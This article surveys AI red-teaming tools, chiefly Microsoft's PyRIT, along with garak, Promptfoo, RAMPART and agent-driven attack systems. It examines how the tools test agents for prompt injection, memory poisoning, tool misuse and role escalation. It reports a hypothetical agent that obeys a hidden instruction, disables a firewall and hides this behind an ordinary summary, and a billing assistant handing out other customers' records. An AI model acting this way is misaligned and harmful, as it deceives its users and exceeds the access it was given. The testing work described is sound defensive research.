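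One part of EXTRA is a network of specialists who can join red-team operations in their own fields, and the other supports academic research. Microsoft has given money to 18 university labs on six continents, without requiring them to work on its products or deliver particular results. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports the same amount for the University of Washington. If all 18 gifts were this size, they would total $450,000.

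## How does PyRIT compare with other open tools, and can it test AI agents?

PyRIT is one of ten open-source tools in Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison last updated on 9 November. Its advice is to choose a tool by what it has to test and who will run it. Five of the ten show how much the jobs differ:

| Tool | Owner | Main job | Latest release | GitHub stars |
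|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Tests that developers configure and rerun as they change an application | 25 October | 26,998 |
| garak | NVIDIA | Scanning a model with a library of ready-made attacks | 16 October | 9,967 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent | Attacking agents and scanning the software around them for known flaws | 5 November | 7,447 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Scripted attacks that adapt to the target's replies | 4 September | 4,777 |
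| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | General evaluations of models and agents | 7 November | 3,209 |

A star is a bookmark that any GitHub user can add with one click, so the last column measures attention, not quality. Promptfoo probably also gets stars from developers who use it only for ordinary testing, not red teaming. In mid-2025, PyRIT had about 2,900 stars, garak 6,100 and Promptfoo 8,600, according to *BLACKICE* (Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, 2025), a paper by AI red teamers at the software company Databricks. Since then, the counts for PyRIT and garak have grown by about two thirds, and Promptfoo's has more than tripled.

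All five tools except Inspect belong to companies that sell AI products or the chips that run them. The tools' code is public, so a sceptical user can at least check what each test does.

### What each tool is for

garak is the closest of these to a conventional security scanner. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, recommends it to teams that have built a chatbot on an open model. It relies mainly on prepared prompts, which look for bias, toxic language, jailbreaks and invented facts, and on detectors that check the replies. A tester can send the same prompts to two models, or to the same model a month later, and compare the results fairly directly. But a prepared prompt can't follow up on a reply that comes close to a leak. PyRIT's multi-turn attacks can, at a price: the attacker model writes different messages each time, so two runs are never quite the same test.

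Promptfoo suits people who are still building an application. They describe the application and the tests in a configuration file, and Promptfoo generates attacks tailored to it and grades the replies. A team can have it run automatically whenever someone changes the code. The open-source edition is free for up to 10,000 probes a month.

Researchers use Inspect to evaluate models and agents in general, not only for red teaming. AI-Infra-Guard covers known security flaws in the servers and add-ons that an agent depends on, which PyRIT does not. Agent Security Index repeats AI-Infra-Guard's warning not to expose its web platform to the public internet, because the platform has no login.

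These tools now overlap more than they used to. Kaplan and colleagues sorted tools into "static" ones, which a user runs from the command line with little programming, and "dynamic" ones, which a user can also extend in Python. They classed garak and Promptfoo as static and PyRIT as dynamic, but PyRIT's scanner can now be used as a static tool too. Its encoding scenario uses two collections of test material from garak, one of slurs and one of malicious web code. According to Microsoft, the scenario can write these texts in 17 encodings, but by default it uses at most three texts from each collection.

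Teams can also use several tools together. BlackIce, described in a paper by Kaplan and colleagues, is a ready-made software container with 14 tools, including PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo. It is modelled on Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with the standard tools for breaking into computer networks. AI tools are difficult to install side by side because they often need different versions of the same supporting software. BlackIce gives each static tool a separate environment and puts PyRIT in a shared one, where a tester can combine it with other Python code. This saves installation work, but each tool still has its own prompts and definition of success, so a 20 per cent failure rate in garak isn't equivalent to one in PyRIT.

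That also makes it hard to say which tool finds the most weaknesses. Agent Security Index compares licences, releases and features, but has run no lab tests. A fair comparison would run every tool against the same target, with the same objectives and number of attempts, and have people check the verdicts.

### What the June 2026 evaluation examined

An AI agent is a system in which a model can take actions as well as produce text, for example by reading email, running code or changing a database. A failure can therefore do damage even if nobody reads the reply. The Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP AI Exchange, a project of the software security organisation OWASP, wrote a guide to red teaming agents that covers 12 categories of threat. In June 2026 they published an evaluation of how well PyRIT could put that guide into practice.

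The evaluators installed PyRIT in a container and connected it to GPT-4 and Azure OpenAI services. They used one scorer that answers yes or no and another that grades from 1 to 5. The Cloud Security Alliance reached these verdicts on seven kinds of agent test:

| Kind of test | Verdict on PyRIT |
|---|---|
| Role escalation: persuading an agent to use permissions it should not have | Supported, with custom prompts |
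| Memory poisoning: giving an agent false memories, such as an approval nobody gave | Supported, but only by judging replies |
| Goal manipulation: gradually changing what an agent is trying to do | Supported, through Crescendo |
| Tool misuse: getting an agent to use its tools against the rules | Partly supported, by judging replies |
| Long tasks, over which an agent's behaviour may drift | Partly supported, with no built-in way to detect drift |
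| Changes in an agent's internal state | Not supported |
| Coordination between several agents | Not supported |

The evaluators also put PyRIT's coverage at over 95 per cent for core red-teaming tasks, 80 per cent for testing how an agent answers hostile prompts, and 40 per cent for checking what an agent's whole system does. They don't explain how they calculated these figures, which look more like expert judgements than measurements.

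The evaluation's only attack results come from a plan for two tests of 20 prompts each. Its tables show 18 refusals for memory poisoning and 19 for tool misuse. These numbers are probably illustrative rather than measured, because the tables appear under the heading "Expected Output Format" and the plan's next step is to carry out the tests.

Real results of that size would not prove much either. The plan predicts that fewer than 5 per cent of the attacks will succeed against a well-guarded model. If 20 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 5 per cent or more would take 59 failures in a row.

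The choice of target is a bigger weakness. The plan's configuration connects PyRIT to a model but lists no database, firewall or stored memory for the model to use. One prompt tells the model to disable the host firewall. A model with no access to a firewall may reply that it can't do that, and the scorer may well count this as a refusal. The same model might behave quite differently if it could control the firewall.

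### Saying and doing

The evaluation's main finding, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that PyRIT scores what an agent says and does not by itself track which tools the agent uses. The Cloud Security Alliance's follow-up article, *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), illustrates this with a firewall example. If an agent replies "I will disable the firewall", PyRIT can record the sentence and score it as a failure, but it does not check whether the agent then sent any command to the firewall.

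This can produce mistakes in both directions. An agent may say it will disable the firewall and then do nothing, perhaps because it lacks permission. PyRIT would report a success even though the firewall is still up, although the reply is still worth knowing about. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An agent could follow an instruction hidden in a document, disable the firewall, and then give its user an ordinary summary of the document. Even an accurate scorer would find nothing wrong if it read only the summary.

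Some of the evaluation's other criticisms were out of date when it appeared. Its scripts use "orchestrators", which the developers had replaced in version 0.10 the year before. The evaluators say PyRIT's ready-made connections are limited to Azure, OpenAI and general web addresses, although it also connects to several other providers. They also say PyRIT has no official curated library of attack patterns, but Microsoft's documentation from the same month lists ten scenarios with built-in datasets and named attack techniques.

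Still, the complaint about the library is partly justified for agents. The ten scenarios mostly test whether a model will produce harmful text or reveal information. None specifically covers tool misuse, false memories or stolen permissions. (The "agent" in the "red team agent" scenario is Microsoft's cloud service, not the system under test.) A team that wants to test for these threats has to write its own objectives.

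The main finding was slightly too broad, because PyRIT could already record a model's tool requests in some cases. In a tool request, the model gives the name of a function and the values to pass to it in a structured format, and the software around the model carries out the request. *FEAT* (ValbuenaVC, 2026), a proposed change to PyRIT's code, described two of PyRIT's connections to OpenAI models as of May 2026. One recorded tool requests but did nothing with them. The other could carry them out with Python functions supplied by the tester and return the results to the model.

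With that second connection, a tester could give a model a fake function for disabling a firewall and see whether the model called it. This shows what the model tried to do, but it tests the model with the tester's own tools, not the agent a company has deployed. A deployed agent usually runs its tools on its own servers and sends back only a reply, so the criticism still applies to such agents.

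ValbuenaVC proposed a single way of handling tools for every type of target, including support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. When a model made a tool request, testers could choose to carry it out, stop immediately, or pass it on unchanged. The proposal was still open in June 2026, shortly before version 1.0, so a team that needs this should check whether its version of PyRIT includes it.

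Teams can write their own targets instead of waiting for it. If they control the agent, they can have the target return the agent's log of tool calls along with its reply. They can then use a fixed rule to search the log for a command to the firewall, which avoids the errors of a scorer that interprets text. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly advises recording the actual tool calls and comparing them with what the model said.

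A tester without access to the logs can sometimes look for the attack's effect instead. If PyRIT plants a prompt injection to make the agent send a message to a test account, the tester only has to check whether the message arrives.

### Microsoft's newer tools for agents

By the time the evaluation appeared, Microsoft had released a separate tool for much of this work. *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (20 May 2026) describes RAMPART as a testing framework built on PyRIT. RAMPART supplies the attacks, and its evaluators can inspect which tools an agent used and what changed as a result. In the firewall example, a developer could write a test that fails if the agent calls the firewall tool, regardless of what the agent tells the user.

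Microsoft considers PyRIT best suited to security researchers who probe a finished system from outside. RAMPART is for the engineers who build the system, and they can add a safety test in the same code change as a new tool or data source. If a red team finds a weakness with PyRIT, the engineers can write a permanent RAMPART test for it, so they notice if a later change brings it back. RAMPART's most mature tests cover prompt injection through documents, emails and similar material.

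Because an agent may behave differently each time, RAMPART can repeat a test and require a minimum share of safe runs. Microsoft gives 80 per cent as an example, which would be too lenient for an agent that can disable a firewall, since it allows one dangerous run in five. Results from only a few runs are also unreliable. An agent that behaves safely 70 per cent of the time would have about a 38 per cent chance of passing a ten-run test with that threshold.

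In September 2026 Microsoft published another agent-testing tool, run-assert-eval, as an add-on for its code editor VS Code. *Microsoft открыла инструмент, который находит дыры и риски в ИИ-агентах* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how it works. Clarity, which Microsoft had released alongside RAMPART, first looks for ways the agent could fail. ASSERT turns these into tests. Agent Control Specification then produces rules that block dangerous actions while the agent runs, and run-assert-eval repeats the same tests to see whether the rules worked.

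PyRIT is not one of these components. A PyRIT user begins with something an attacker might want, whereas Microsoft designed ASSERT to begin with a company's own requirements, written in ordinary language. Microsoft gives the example of a policy that nobody may see sensitive customer data without verified authorisation. An ordinary customer could expose a failure of that policy without attacking anything.

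Microsoft demonstrated the September tool on a billing assistant that was supposed to deal with only one customer's account. In 12 of 40 relevant conversations (30 per cent), the assistant handed over another customer's full record. After the new rules blocked any tool call with the wrong account number, the rate fell to 5.9 per cent, and the assistant refused no legitimate requests.

This is encouraging, but it is one small demonstration by the tool's maker. The 5.9 per cent can't be a share of the same 40 conversations, because two failures would be 5 per cent and three would be 7.5. The number of relevant conversations must have changed between runs, for instance to 34 with two failures, even though the tests were supposed to stay the same.

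### Letting an agent run the attacks

Agents can also do the testing. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) argues that testers spend too much time assembling attacks and too little thinking about the target. It presents an agent that takes a goal in plain language, chooses the attacks, runs them and writes the report. The agent can draw on more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 scorers, and the tester can give it follow-up instructions such as "try a different attack". The paper claims that this reduces weeks of work to hours.

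Their evidence is a case study on Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in 2025. The agent's attacks succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, on goals such as getting instructions for deploying ransomware, and nobody had to write code. An agent can therefore carry out a campaign from start to finish, but it's unclear from this study how much the agent's choices contributed, because the main attack was TAP, a published method that PyRIT also includes. A skilled tester with PyRIT might have done as well on the same model, though probably not as quickly.

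The authors work for Dreadnode, which sells this technology, so they had a commercial reason to make existing tools look laborious. Dreadnode also runs Crucible, the puzzle site used in one of Microsoft's PyRIT demonstrations. On 3 November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode. The authors write that PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo all require users to write code, which is true of PyRIT's Python framework but not of its scanner. But they know PyRIT well. Dheekonda was one of its original engineers, and Dreadnode's own library includes some of PyRIT's converters.

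PyRIT users can try something similar without changing tools. *pyrit-mcp*, a small independent project, gives an AI assistant 42 functions for operating PyRIT, so a tester can request an attack in conversation instead of learning the commands. Someone still has to check the scorers' results, and an assistant left running overnight can produce a great many of them.
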